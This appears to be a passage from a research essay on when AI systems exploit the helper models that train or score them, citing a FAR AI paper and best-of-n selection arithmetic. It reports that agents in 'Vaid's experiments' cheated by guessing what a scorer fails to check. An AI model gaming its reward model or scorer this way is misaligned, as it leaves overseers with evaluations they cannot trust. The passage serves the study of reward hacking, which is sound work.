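How likely a model is to exploit another model depends on its training and abilities. FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) discusses "helpers", models that help train or check a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper if the helper's output is its training signal, or if it has situational awareness, meaning roughly that it understands its own circumstances. Its ability also matters, including the computing resources it has to develop an exploit. It is less likely to exploit the helper if it is pursuing a goal that has little to do with the helper's output.

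Current models meet some of these conditions. Developers often train the base policy on a reward model and then reuse that reward model for selection, so the policy has both an incentive and an opportunity to learn the reward model's weaknesses. Cheating as the first-round agents did in Vaid's experiments requires only a correct guess about what the scorer fails to check, not a detailed model of the scorer.

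If the base policy was already trained against the scorer, cutting n from 64 to 1 removes at most 6 bits of selection and leaves the selection that training built into the policy. Selecting with a scorer that wasn't used in training would probably help more, because the policy has had less chance to learn that scorer's weaknesses. It won't help with weaknesses that the two scorers share.
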